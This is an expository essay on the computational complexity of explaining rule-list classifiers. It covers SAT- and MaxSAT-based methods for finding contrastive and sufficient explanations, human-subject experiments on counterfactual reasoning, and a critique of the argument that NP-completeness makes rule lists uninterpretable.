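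Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that would be in NP if SAT questions could be answered instantly. A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. The entry for the smallest sufficient explanation of a rule list follows from Bassan and colleagues' proof for DNF formulas, because a DNF formula is a rule list in which every rule predicts 1 and the default rule predicts 0.

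Rule lists therefore share all three entries with neural networks, although questions about a short list are much easier to answer. Audemard and colleagues found a similar division between models for nine kinds of question, such as whether a feature is irrelevant to a prediction. All nine can be answered quickly for decision trees, but none can for rule lists, neural networks or ensembles of trees, unless P = NP.

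Perceptrons are easy because each feature adds a fixed amount to a total score, whatever the other features are. To find the smallest change, we work out how far changing each feature would move the score towards the other prediction, then change the features with the largest effects first until the prediction changes. Unlike in a rule list, no change can undo the benefit of another.

The same method works for additive models, which assign a separate score to each value of each feature and compare the sum with a threshold. If a feature can take several values, we use the one that moves the total furthest in the desired direction.

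The problem is hard for neural networks because they can represent any logical formula. The table does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, so Barceló and colleagues also studied the case where only a few features may change. If the precision of the networks' weights is restricted and an unproven assumption from parameterized complexity holds, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

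Combining easy models into an ensemble can produce a hard model. Bassan and colleagues found that ensembles remain hard even when every member has a small, fixed size. But the difficulty does depend on the number and type of members.

If the number of trees is fixed, finding the smallest change is fast. For each combination of one leaf per tree, we check whether a single input can reach all the leaves and count the changes needed to reach them. Three trees with 20 leaves each give only 8,000 combinations.

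For perceptrons, two members are enough to make the problem hard. One can test whether a weighted sum is at least some number, and the other whether it is at most that number. Both conditions hold only if the sum equals that number, and deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a given total is NP-complete.

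## Finding the answer with a SAT solver

In practice, we can answer a why-not question by turning the rule list into a formula, the reverse of the translation in the NP-completeness proof, and running a SAT solver on the formula. The solver either finds an assignment that makes the formula true, which gives us a flip, or proves that no flip exists.

### From a rule list to a formula

A flip exists when some rule with a different prediction can apply while every earlier rule fails. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva express this in a single formula, which we can build as follows:

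1. Represent each yes/no feature by a variable. A feature with more values gets one variable per value, with extra clauses that make exactly one of them true.
2. For each rule k before the default, add a variable tₖ, with clauses that make it true exactly when all the rule's conditions hold.
3. For each of these rules that gives the present prediction, add the clause (NOT tₖ OR t₁ OR … OR tₖ₋₁). Rule k then either fails or comes after another rule that applies.
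4. If the default rule gives the present prediction, add the clause (t₁ OR … OR tₘ), where m is the number of rules before it.

Steps 3 and 4 stop every rule with the current prediction from determining the outcome. Some rule always determines the outcome, so it must be one with a different prediction. If the person wants one particular outcome, the same steps can exclude the rules for all other outcomes.

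For the seven-rule loan list, step 3 gives (NOT t₁), then (NOT t₂ OR t₁), and so on. The first clause forces R1 to fail, so the second forces R2 to fail, and the same reasoning continues through all seven rules. The result is equivalent to the seven-clause formula from our first translation of the list.

The clauses matter more when rules with different predictions alternate. In the hollyhock list, the first and third rules predict "hollyhock", so changing the prediction for a plant with all four features requires satisfying (NOT t₁) and (NOT t₃ OR t₁ OR t₂). The third rule's conditions can still hold, as long as the second rule applies first. Making the foliage non-deciduous satisfies both clauses. Otherwise, the plant must lose its heart-shaped leaves and either its large flowers or its light green stem.

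This encoding is repetitive because each clause in step 3 lists all the earlier rules again. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also tried a more structured encoding with extra variables but found no significant gain in initial experiments.

To restrict the search to the allowed features, we add a one-literal clause for every other feature, which fixes it at its starting value. Suppose the loan applicant at 0000 can change only a and c. We add (NOT b) and (NOT d), and the solver can draw the consequences:

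- R2's clause, (NOT a OR b OR d), forces a=0.
- R1's clause, (a OR b OR c), then forces c=1.
- R7's clause, (a OR NOT c OR d), is now false, so no flip exists.

The solver doesn't have to guess any values here. On harder formulas it does, and when a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver derives a new clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. A program can pass the fixed values as temporary assumptions, which lets it query the same list many times without rebuilding the formula or discarding the derived clauses.

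### Withdrawing features one at a time

A single call may return a flip that changes more features than necessary. To remove the superfluous ones, we can use the deletion method, the earlier procedure that withdraws allowed features one at a time. For the applicant at 0000, withdrawing c, b, d and a in that order gives:

| Call | Features allowed | Flip found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 1111 | Start withdrawing |
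| 2 | a, b, d | 1100 | Withdraw c |
| 3 | a, d | 1001 | Withdraw b |
| 4 | a | None | Keep d |
| 5 | d | None | Keep a |

The method returns {a, d} after five solver calls. If we try d first, then c, b and a, it also takes five calls but returns {a, b}.

The result contains no unnecessary features. The method kept each one because the other features allowed at that point could not flip the prediction on their own. Later steps only remove features from that set, so each kept feature is still needed at the end.

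We can often save calls by checking which features a flip left unchanged. If the first call had returned 1001, we could have withdrawn b and c immediately. The program by Ignatiev and Marques-Silva uses a related shortcut for contrastive explanations. It fixes the features that the latest flip left unchanged, then looks for a flip that leaves at least one more unchanged. When none exists, the remaining features form a contrastive explanation. Starting from 1001, this takes one more call, because no flip keeps b, c and either a or d at 0.

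### Finding the smallest change

The deletion method can miss the smallest change. The applicant at 0010 has two contrastive explanations, {a, d} and {a, b, c}, and withdrawing d first leads to the larger one.

Finding the smallest change is a MaxSAT problem. A MaxSAT solver receives hard clauses, which it must satisfy, and soft clauses, of which it satisfies as many as possible. The hard clauses describe a flip, and each soft clause is satisfied if one feature keeps its starting value. For the applicant at 0010, the best solution is 1011, which satisfies the soft clauses for b and c and changes the other two features.

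Many MaxSAT solvers begin by trying to satisfy every soft clause. If that fails, they identify a group of soft clauses that cannot all hold, allow one of them to fail, and try again. At 0010, a=0 alone guarantees refusal, so a must change. Together, b=0 and d=0 also guarantee refusal, so at least one of b and d must change too. The two groups share no feature, so flipping the prediction requires at least two changes.

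*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) studies a related problem, in which the new input must also lie within a given distance of the original.

### Listing every explanation

One way to list all contrastive explanations is to find one, add a clause that requires at least one of its features to keep its starting value, and repeat. For the applicant at 0000, after finding {a, d}, we would add the clause (NOT a OR NOT d). The solver could then find 1100, which gives {a, b}. Adding a second clause, (NOT a OR NOT b), leaves no flips, so the list is complete.

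Another method uses the hitting-set duality to find both contrastive and sufficient explanations. A MaxSAT solver finds a smallest set of features that contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation found so far, and a SAT solver checks whether fixing those features rules out a flip. If it does, the set is a sufficient explanation, and later sets may not contain it. If the SAT solver finds a flip, the program reduces it to a new contrastive explanation.

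| Step | Features fixed at 0 | Flip found | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1001 | Contrastive: {a, d} |
| 2 | a | None | Sufficient: {a} |
| 3 | d | 1100 | Contrastive: {a, b} |
| 4 | b, d | None | Sufficient: {b, d} |

Any set that hits both {a, d} and {a, b} contains either a or both b and d. No new proposal is possible after step 4, so the program has found every explanation of both kinds.

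A fast solver does not reduce the number of explanations to be listed. In the earlier example with 20 pairs of features, the applicant with 1 on every feature has only 20 sufficient explanations but more than a million contrastive ones.

### The 2021 experiment

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested whether these methods work on lists learned from real data. They split each of 72 data sets into five parts and trained on four at a time, which gave 360 training sets. They used the program CN2 to learn a rule list from each. They left out learners such as CORELS, whose lists had only a couple of rules and were too simple to be interesting.

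For every case in the full data set, the program had to find all contrastive explanations, all sufficient explanations, or both. It ran on a laptop with a limit of 1,800 seconds per list.

| | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in a list | 6 | 2,055 |
| Conditions in a list | 6 | 6,754 |
| Clauses in the formula | 9 | 3,932,987 |
| Contrastive explanations per data set | 23 | 248,825 |
| Sufficient explanations per data set | 16 | 72,838 |

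The program finished every list with all three methods tested. According to slides by Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, each run took less than 1,000 seconds. For the data set with 248,825 contrastive explanations, that is at most about 4 milliseconds per explanation.

The solver therefore handled these learned lists quickly even though the problem is NP-complete. It was fast not only because flips were easy to find, since every sufficient explanation requires a proof that no flip exists while its features stay fixed, and the solver completed tens of thousands of these proofs for some data sets. But none of the lists was constant, since a constant list has no contrastive explanations. The experiment therefore did not include the case in which every feature may change and still no flip exists.

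The contrastive explanations were short, averaging at most 2.8 features per input, while sufficient explanations averaged up to 15.8. Listing contrastive explanations directly was fastest for most lists, but it slowed on some, probably because the blocking clauses accumulated. The two-solver method was fastest overall when its first solver proposed sufficient explanations.

The formulas were easier to solve than their clause counts suggest. The encoding adds a clause for every pair of a feature's values to ensure that the feature takes only one, so a feature with 1,000 values needs 499,500 clauses. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva chose this encoding to see how the solver would perform on large formulas.

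Newer solvers can avoid the translation into yes/no variables. *Dsat* (Zhang, Zhou and Darwiche, 2026) describes one that works directly with sets of values. Suppose X and Y can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4. One constraint requires that X is 2 or 4. Another requires that X is 1 or 3, or that Y is 1 or 2. Dsat infers in one step that Y is 1 or 2. A solver using the usual yes/no encodings cannot infer this without guessing.

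On random formulas with 15 variables of 64 values each, Dsat took about 0.1 seconds on average, compared with about 10 seconds for two solvers that used yes/no variables. Zhang and colleagues tested random formulas, planning problems and circuit conversion, but not rule lists. Their results suggest that a solver like Dsat could be faster on rule lists with many-valued variables, although the 2021 solver was already fast enough for the lists it was given.

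### Ruling out impossible inputs

The 2021 program could change features independently, so some of its flips may describe people who could not exist. We can exclude these inputs by writing background knowledge as clauses and adding them to the formula. Suppose that, in the loan example, d=1 is possible only when b=1. The clause (NOT d OR b) rules out 1001 and 1011. The applicant at 0000 can no longer flip the prediction by changing a and d, so {a, b} is the only contrastive explanation left.

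In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract such knowledge from the training data. Their program looks for rules that relate features to one another and have no exceptions in the data. Limited to five feature values per rule, it found an average of 1,964 rules per data set. The rules were more than 99% accurate on data held back for testing.

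One of their examples predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000:

- IF status = married THEN yes
- IF sex = male, relationship ≠ husband THEN no
- OTHERWISE yes

The prediction is "no" for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". Changing his status to married would flip it. But suppose the background knowledge includes two rules: men who are not in a family are separated, and husbands are married. The first rule prevents changing only his status, and the second prevents changing only his relationship. Flipping the prediction then requires changing both, unless the value for sex changes.

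Yu and colleagues use only the first rule to arrive at status and relationship as the answer. That is not quite right, because without the second rule, changing his relationship to "husband" would be enough.

Background knowledge rules out some inputs, so it can remove ways to flip the prediction but can't add any. Any set of changes that flips the prediction with background knowledge also flips it without, so every contrastive explanation found with background knowledge contains an ordinary one. Sufficient explanations can become shorter because they have to hold for fewer inputs. The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for CN2 lists, before and after Yu and colleagues added the extracted rules.

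| Data set | Contrastive, before | Contrastive, after | Sufficient, before | Sufficient, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.00 | 1.60 | 7.46 | 3.65 |
| Compas | 1.01 | 1.15 | 5.65 | 3.74 |
| Lending | 1.00 | 1.41 | 5.30 | 4.30 |
| Recidivism | 1.00 | 1.23 | 9.51 | 5.58 |

Some changes were much larger than the averages. For some inputs in the wider test, the smallest contrastive explanation grew from one feature to 14. A person who followed the original answer would have been trying to reach a combination of values that the extracted rules exclude.

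Background rules can also exclude too much, since a combination that is missing from the data may still be possible. For example, the rule that men outside a family are separated is false for men who have never married. Yu and colleagues therefore provide a way to find which rules affected a sufficient explanation. It tries removing the background rules one at a time and keeps only those the guarantee needs, so a person can check them.

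The extra clauses add little time. Across 62 versions of 24 data sets, finding a contrastive explanation for a rule list took an average of 1 millisecond without background knowledge and 2 milliseconds with it. For boosted trees, the averages were 97 and 151 milliseconds. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools that estimate by sampling which features matter, took about 4 and 43 seconds per explanation for the same rule lists. Without background knowledge, only 6% of LIME's explanations and 49% of SHAP's were correct by the exact definitions.

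Later work has extended the use of constraints. *ReasonX* (2026) lets users state their own constraints on flips for decision trees. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) argues that sufficient explanations require more than excluding impossible inputs, because constraints can also make one explanation depend on another.

### Language models and explicit rules

Language models can also explain decisions made by explicit rules, but they are less reliable than a solver. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested 20 models on refusals from seven systems for access control and US benefits. These systems are not ordered lists, but a person may still have to avoid several refusing rules at once. An explanation passed if some change to the features it cited could reverse the refusal without changing what the person had asked for. On refusals with several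 reasons, explanations from Anthropic and OpenAI models passed 92% to 99% of the time, while those from open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons, the Anthropic and OpenAI models averaged 84%, mostly at low reasoning effort. An explanation could pass without giving the right new values. When Arunkumar V asked three of the smaller models exactly what to change, following their advice reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21% of cases.

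## How well people answer such questions by hand

A solver can find a flip in a learned rule list within milliseconds, but we don't know how long a person would need or how often they would succeed. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have asked people to find flips in rule lists of increasing length, or to recognise lists for which no flip exists. The closest evidence comes from experiments with unordered rules, decision trees and small logic puzzles.

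### Checking a change that someone else proposes

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe counterfactual reasoning as identifying which changes to an input would lead to a different output, which is the task of finding a flip. They left this task for later work and tested a simpler one, verification, in which people decide whether a given output fits the input and the rules.

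The researchers recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 452. Nearly all of the others had failed the practice questions. The rules described which foods or medicines suited invented aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. For example, a rule might recommend spices, or vegetables with grains, for an alien that is calm, or that is nodding on a sunny day. The rule sets had two, six or ten lines. Each extra line added between 3.3 and 3.8 seconds to the response time, while accuracy fell only slightly.

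Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, extended this work to three tasks:

- Simulation: choose an output that the rules recommend for a given input.
- Verification: decide whether a given output fits the rules and the input.
- Counterfactual: decide whether the answer to the verification question would change if a stated feature replaced one of the input's features.

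The counterfactual question therefore now included a change, such as replacing "hoarse" with "anxious", so people no longer had to find one and only had to work out its effect.

The study consisted of six experiments, three about food and three about medicine, with 150 recruits each. In each domain, one experiment varied the size of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output), another varied the number of new concepts people had to work out from the input, and the third varied how often the input's features recurred in the rules. Of the 900 recruits, 367 remained in the analysis. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who were already fairly good at such tasks.

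The table compares counterfactual questions with simulation questions. The times come from correct answers only. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were half the odds for a simulation question.

| What varied | Setting | Extra time | Odds ratio for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the rule set | Medicine | 21.0 seconds | 0.24 |
| Size of the rule set | Food | 13.7 seconds | 0.18 |
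| New concepts | Medicine | 8.6 seconds | 0.69 |
| New concepts | Food | 19.9 seconds | 0.46 |
| Repeated features | Medicine | 20.3 seconds | 0.34 |
| Repeated features | Food | 16.6 seconds | 0.51 |

All the differences were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, except the two for new concepts in the medicine setting. If people got 95% of simulation questions right, these ratios would mean they got between 78% and 93% of counterfactual questions right.

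Some of this difficulty is unsurprising, because a counterfactual question requires two checks, one for each input. If mistakes in the two checks were independent, the odds of a correct answer would be about half those for a single verification. The observed odds were between a tenth and two fifths of those for verification, so something else probably made the task harder. People may have misread the question. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the same study, mentions informal feedback that the two kinds of question were hard to tell apart. The researchers used different colours to distinguish the two kinds.

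The size of the rule set mattered less. Each extra line added about one second and had no clear effect on accuracy, while each new concept added about six seconds. Lage and colleagues think people took longer over harder questions, instead of making more mistakes, because the instructions put accuracy before speed. Their statistical model assumes that an extra line adds the same time in every task, so it can't show whether counterfactual questions get harder faster than other tasks as the rule set grows.

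On the loan list, one such question is whether the applicant at 0000 would still be refused with a=1. Someone could answer correctly for each of the four features without discovering that changing both a and b would get the applicant the loan. These experiments tested only whether people can check a given change, which is the easy part of the why-not question.

They also used unordered rules, so participants did not have to check whether an earlier rule took precedence. That may have made the tasks easier than they would be with rule lists. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in which people described the boundaries between predictions faster and more accurately from rule sets than from rule lists.

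### Finding a change in a decision tree

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked people to find changes that would alter a prediction, but in decision trees rather than rule lists. The trees classified animals as mammals, birds, fish and so on, using features such as whether the animal has a backbone or lays eggs. In the "explain" task, people saw a tree, an animal and a different target class. They had to say which of the animal's features would have to change to reach that class, which would have to stay the same, and which were irrelevant.

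The 52 people who completed this task answered 87.7% of its 18 questions correctly and took an average of 27.3 seconds per question. When the task was only to classify an animal, accuracy was 97.6% and the average time was 17.8 seconds. Part of the extra time in the "explain" task was spent entering the answer, which took one click for each test on the path, compared with one click in total for classification.

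Experience made more difference when people had to find changes. Experts with a doctorate in data mining classified 99% of the animals correctly and got 96% of the "explain" questions right. Students who had taken at least an introductory data mining course got 83% of the "explain" questions right.

The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. Piltaver and colleagues found that the depth of the leaf people had to reach affected their performance more than the size of the tree did. When the leaf was deeper, people answered more slowly and, in every task except classification, made more mistakes.

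These results show that people can find flips in small trees, where a single path contains every condition that has to hold, unlike a rule in a rule list. The target class in the experiment was also always one that the tree could predict, so people never had to show that no change would work.

### Solving small NP-complete puzzles

In some experiments, people have worked on 3-SAT problems directly. In one, 24 people each received 64 puzzles with five variables. The screen showed a light bulb for each clause, with three switches below it for the literals. Changing a variable updated all its switches, and a bulb lit up when its clause was true. People had up to 110 seconds to decide whether some setting would light every bulb, and then answered yes or no.

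Each puzzle corresponds to a why-not question about a rule list with five yes/no features and three conditions per rule. Lighting every bulb means breaking every rule before the default. The analysis left out two people whose accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The others were right 87% of the time, with individual scores from 75% to 98%. The average time per puzzle was 60 seconds.

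The puzzles had 10, 24 or 35 clauses. About half of random formulas with five variables and 24 clauses are satisfiable, which puts the 24-clause puzzles in the hard region for random 3-SAT. The odds of answering them correctly were about a fifth of the odds for the other two sizes. Accuracy did not differ clearly between 10 and 35 clauses, although the 35-clause puzzles took longer. A longer rule list may therefore take longer to read without causing more mistakes, if its extra rules make it easier to see that no flip exists.

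People made more mistakes when a solution existed than when none did, so they overlooked solutions more often than they imagined them. For a rule list, the equivalent mistake would be to tell an applicant that nothing could change the decision when something could. The fewer solutions a puzzle had, the more often people missed them. If the same holds for rule lists, adding R8 and R9 to the loan list should make a flip harder to find, since they cut the number of inputs that lead to "grant" from four to one.

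The experimenters limited people to 20 clicks per puzzle to discourage trial and error. Even so, the bulbs showed people at once which clauses each change had made true or false, which a printed rule list would not do. With five variables, there were also only 32 possible assignments, so the results do not show how accuracy would fall with 20 or 40 features.

In two other NP-complete problems, people also did worse on puzzles from the region where about half have a solution. In the travelling salesperson problem, they had to decide whether a route of at most a given length could connect 20 cities, and their overall accuracy was 85%. In the knapsack problem, they had to decide whether some of six items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit, and their overall accuracy was 83%. In a later knapsack experiment, reported in *The neural dynamics associated with computational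 complexity*, average accuracy was 78%, and individual scores ranged from 48% to 95%.

Finding the best solution, like finding the smallest change, is a different task from deciding whether a solution exists. In the optimisation version of the knapsack problem, people try to pack the most valuable set of items that the weight limit allows. A greedy method adds the items with the most value per unit of weight first. Sahni-k is the number of items that someone has to choose correctly before the greedy method can complete the best solution, so it is 0 if the greedy method finds that solution without help.

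*How Humans Solve Complex Problems* reports that people succeeded less often when Sahni-k was higher, as they had in an earlier experiment with 124 participants. In *Not so smart?*, which tested drugs that people take to improve their thinking, participants solved 50.3% of the knapsack problems and also did worse as Sahni-k rose.

The same idea applies to the list with rules H1 to H6, where the smallest change is to p and q. The greedy method starts with r and makes three changes. If the applicant chooses p first, the greedy method then finds q, so the equivalent of Sahni-k is 1. The knapsack results suggest that people would find the smallest change less often on such a list than on one where the greedy method works from the start, but nobody seems to have tested this.

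How a problem is presented visually may also affect how well people solve it. *Human Performance on Hard Non-Euclidean Graph Problems* (Carruthers, Masson and Stege, 2012) reviews experiments in which people found nearly shortest routes between points on a map, in time that grew roughly in proportion to the number of points. In another study it reviews, people did not come close to the best route when the distances did not follow ordinary geometry. A rule list has no geometry to help people find an answer, so good performance on maps is weak evidence that people would do well with rule lists.

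Finding the smallest change is closer to set cover, which is equivalent to the hitting set problem. *The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems* reports that the pattern of links between sets and elements predicts how well people solve set cover by hand. For rule lists, the corresponding pattern is which features each rule tests.

### A recipe for answering "why?"

*No silver bullet* gives a recipe that a person could follow to explain why a rule list made a prediction:

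1. Take every feature that the rule that applied tests.
2. For each earlier rule with a different prediction, find the first condition that fails and add its feature.

The resulting set guarantees the prediction. As long as its features keep their values, the conditions of the rule that applied still hold, and no earlier rule with a different prediction can apply.

Sometimes the recipe gives a perfect answer. The input 1011 reaches the default rule of the seven-rule loan list and leads to "grant". The first condition to fail in each of R1 to R7 tests a, d, b, d, a, a and a respectively. The recipe therefore returns {a, b, d}, which has no superfluous features.

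At 0010, R7 applies, and all the earlier rules also predict "refuse". The recipe returns the three features that R7 tests, {a, c, d}, although a=0 alone guarantees the refusal.

Unnecessary features can remain because the recipe ignores the rules below the one that applied. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example with seven features in which the recipe returns {1, 2, 4}. Feature 4 is unnecessary because if it changes, a later rule gives the same prediction. To notice this, a person would have to read the rest of the list and work out which of its rules could apply.

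They measured how often this happens by having one program follow such a recipe for rule lists learned by CN2. A second program then removed features from each answer until none was superfluous. An answer's redundancy is the share of its features that the second program removed.

Averaged over all the cases in a data set, the share of superfluous features reached about 50% for CN2 lists. For decision trees, the answer used every feature on the path to the leaf, and the average reached about 60% for trees from the learning program IAI and more for trees from another program, ITI. These figures are for the data sets with the most redundancy, so typical averages were lower. Many data sets included cases with no superfluous features, while in some cases 80% to 100% of the features were superfluous.

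The figures for rule lists may also overstate the redundancy of the recipe above. According to the description of the experiment, the program added a failed condition from every earlier rule, including rules with the same prediction. At 0010, this adds b to the answer. If the second program then reduces the answer to {a}, it removes three of four features instead of two of three.

This experiment measured the redundancy of a fixed recipe for why questions. No people took part, and a person might do better or worse. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev did better by hand on a published decision tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, which they could not get in a form that their software could analyse. They found that at least 10 of the 19 tests on one path were superfluous.

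They conjecture that every fixed manual method returns superfluous features for some rule list. This can only be true of methods that limit effort, because writing out a table of every input, as we did for the loan list, is also a manual method and gives exact answers. Such a table is practical only when there are few features.

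## Does NP-completeness show that people cannot answer?

In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use their theorem about rule lists to draw a conclusion about people. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a model is interpretable, a person can answer questions about its predictions by inspecting it.
2. Deciding whether any change to the input would alter a rule list's prediction is NP-complete.
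3. It is unrealistic to expect people to solve NP-complete problems by inspection.
4. So rule lists are not interpretable for someone who asks why a prediction was not another one.

Siala and colleagues repeat this reasoning two years later, arguing that without software to compute explanations, people would have to solve NP-hard problems by hand. The NP-completeness proof is correct, so the dispute is about what interpretability requires and what people can do.

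### The definition of comprehensibility

*No silver bullet* proposes a stricter term, "comprehensible", because "interpretable" has no agreed meaning. A model is comprehensible if a person can find a sufficient explanation of a prediction by inspecting the model, without automated analysis.

This definition covers only why questions, although the paper's conclusion applies the term to why-not questions too. The natural extension would be to find a contrastive explanation by hand, or show that none exists. Superfluous features do less harm in a contrastive explanation than in an answer to a why question. For example, under rules R1 to R7, the loan applicant at 0000 can get the loan by changing a, c and d, even though c could have stayed the same. The NP-completeness result doesn't depend on whether superfluous features are allowed, since it concerns only whether some set of changes flips the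 prediction.

The definition also does not specify who the person is, how much time they have or how often they must succeed. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev rely on worked examples and their own judgement of what an average decision maker would notice.

Their remarks on decision trees undermine the link between complexity and human ability. A fast method lists every contrastive explanation of a tree's prediction, but they consider the bookkeeping too much for the average person. If they are right, a problem can be easy in complexity theory and still too hard for people. Whether a person can answer then depends on how much work the particular model requires, which may be small for a short rule list.

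### Particular lists and the worst case

Comprehensibility depends on the particular model, but NP-completeness describes a problem that covers rule lists of any length. The theorem does not establish how long a list must be before the question becomes hard for a person. For any finite collection of lists, the problem is easy by the standards of complexity theory, because an algorithm could look up the answers in a table.

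The general result may matter little for a short rule list. For example, there are only four ways to break the rules in the three-rule list for Broward County, so a person can go through them all.

Learned lists can be much longer. The longest in the 2021 solver experiment had 2,055 rules, and nobody would want to search it by hand, even if the problem had a fast method. But few people would call such a list interpretable. The argument that people cannot answer why-not questions about interpretable models is weak if the lists that are hard to search are not the ones people consider interpretable.

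The argument that people cannot answer has more force for lists of intermediate length. A random list with 91 three-condition rules over 20 features fills a couple of pages, and a person can trace a prediction through it in minutes. Finding a change that flips the prediction by trying inputs could mean checking a million of them. Someone who followed the steps of a good solver by hand would rarely have to guess, but would have to reread the rules many times to see what follows from each choice.

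The theorem applies even when people need only a flip that works, not the best one, because it concerns whether any flip exists. Avoiding only some of the refusing rules doesn't help. With rules R1 to R10, the applicant at 0000 already avoids nine of the ten refusing rules but is still refused because of R1.

In practice, an applicant may know of someone who got the loan, and matching that person's details would change the prediction. But if the applicant can't make some of those changes, deciding whether the prediction can be changed is hard again. To tell an applicant truthfully that nothing within their power would help, the lender must rule out every combination of allowed changes.

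### Computers face the same theorem

NP-completeness applies to every method, whether a person or a computer carries it out. *No silver bullet* notes in a footnote that NP-hard problems may have algorithms that are efficient in practice but not in the worst case. Its recommendation to use solvers depends on this, and in its own experiment they took a small fraction of a second per case. If the theorem does not rule out software succeeding on the lists that occur in practice, it does not rule out people succeeding on them either. The claim that people fail where software succeeds needs a separate argument.

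Speed is one such reason. Suppose a person takes ten seconds to check an input against a list, and a computer checks a million inputs per second. In an hour, the person could try every input for a list with eight yes/no features, and the computer could do the same for a list with 31. The computer is ten million times faster, but each extra feature doubles the work, so it can handle only 23 more features than the person.

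Better methods widen the gap between computers and people. When Crawford and Auton tested their solver on hard random formulas, the number of guesses doubled with roughly every 20 extra variables. If the running time grew at the same rate, a computer ten million times faster than a person could handle about 465 more features in the same time. Solvers also store the clauses they derive from failed guesses, without losing or miscopying any. A person could keep the same records on paper, but only slowly.

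These are good reasons to use a solver for a long list, but they also apply to long division, which has a fast method.

### The tractable cognition thesis

Some cognitive scientists have proposed a principle that connects complexity theory to people. People have limited time and memory, so any function that describes a human mental capacity must be one that limited resources can compute. van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, calls this the tractable cognition thesis and considers two versions:

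- The P-Cognition thesis counts a problem as tractable if it has a polynomial-time method.
- The FPT-Cognition thesis counts a problem as tractable if it is fixed-parameter tractable for quantities that are small in practice.

The thesis is mainly a test for psychological theories. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that a theory misdescribes what people do if it attributes an intractable function to them. By this test, a sound theory of human reasoning cannot include an ability to solve SAT, but it could include an ability to solve 2-SAT. Likewise, people would have no general ability to answer why-not questions about rule lists, but they might have one for lists of two-condition rules on yes/no features.

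Finding a smallest change is fixed-parameter tractable when both the rules and the change are small. With three conditions per rule and at most three changes, the search that breaks one rule at a time tries at most 27 sequences for each target rule. This bound doesn't apply to showing that no change of any size flips the prediction, because the number of changes no longer has a small limit. That question is hard even when every rule has three conditions.

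The step from NP-completeness to human inability therefore needs several conditions:

- People must be expected to answer for every list of some kind, however long.
- The problem must remain hard for lists of that kind, and no quantity that would make it tractable may stay small.
- P must differ from NP, or the corresponding assumption about parameterized problems must hold.
- The tractable cognition thesis must be true of people.

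Even when all four conditions hold, they imply only that people fail on some lists of that kind. Three-rule lists do not meet the condition about length.

Conversely, a fixed-parameter method doesn't guarantee that people can answer a why-not question. With 1,000 target rules and 27 sequences for each, a person would have to work through 27,000 sequences, which would take 450 hours at one minute per sequence. Besold and Robere (2013) acknowledge in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* that treating such problems as efficiently solvable takes judgement.

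They also describe a possible link with how people think. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when a fast method can shrink each instance to an equivalent one whose size is limited by the parameter alone. In experiments on problem-solving, people often simplify problems in a roughly similar way. Suppose the applicant at 0000 can change only a and c, so b and d stay at 0. Of the rules R1 to R7, the applicant can cross out R3, R5 and R6, which can no longer apply, and delete the conditions on b and d from the rest. R2 then gives a refusal whenever a=1, and R1 and R7 give one whenever a=0. The applicant has therefore shown that no flip exists without trying any inputs.

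### Objections to the thesis

The most direct objection is that brains are finite, while complexity theory studies inputs that grow without bound. Besold and Robere reply that hardness results still indicate a limit on the size of the instances that a finite system can solve comfortably, though this limit depends on the problem and the details of the proof. This is a reasonable defence of the thesis, but it doesn't help the argument against rule lists because the theorem doesn't locate the limit. Only experiments can show whether it is three rules, 30 or 300, and nobody appears to have run them.

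Others object that people use heuristics, quick methods that are usually right. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that if a fast heuristic for an NP-complete problem were wrong on only finitely many inputs, a table of corrections would turn it into a fast exact method, which would mean P = NP. So unless P = NP, any fast procedure for why-not questions fails on infinitely many lists, though all of those lists could be longer than any in use.

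Combining heuristics doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose that whenever a flip existed, at least one of ten fast heuristics found it. We could run all ten and check each proposed flip against the list. If none worked, we would know that no flip existed. This would be a fast exact method, so no such set of heuristics exists unless P = NP.

A defender of rule lists might say that people only have to deal with the lists they actually meet. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this kind of restriction if the theorist describes the relevant inputs and shows that the problem is tractable for them. This is possible for lists with one condition per rule, and for lists with few rules and few conditions in each. But "the lists that people find readable" does not yet describe the inputs well enough to show that the problem is tractable for them.

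Allowing some wrong answers may not make the problem tractable either. Van Rooij and colleagues warn that SAT remains intractable when an answer only has to be more reliable than a random guess. This is true if the margin over guessing is fixed. Under standard assumptions, no fast method that uses random choices can be right with probability at least 51% on every formula. A fast method can beat guessing by a margin that shrinks towards zero as formulas grow, but that margin is too small to be useful. People could still do much better than 51% on average if most of the rule lists they see are easy.

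The evidence is mixed on whether people find tasks with higher computational complexity harder. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews work on forming categories, understanding language and reasoning about other people, and reports several cases in which the P-Cognition thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version succeeds. In one case of social reasoning, however, the tasks people found harder were not the ones with higher complexity.

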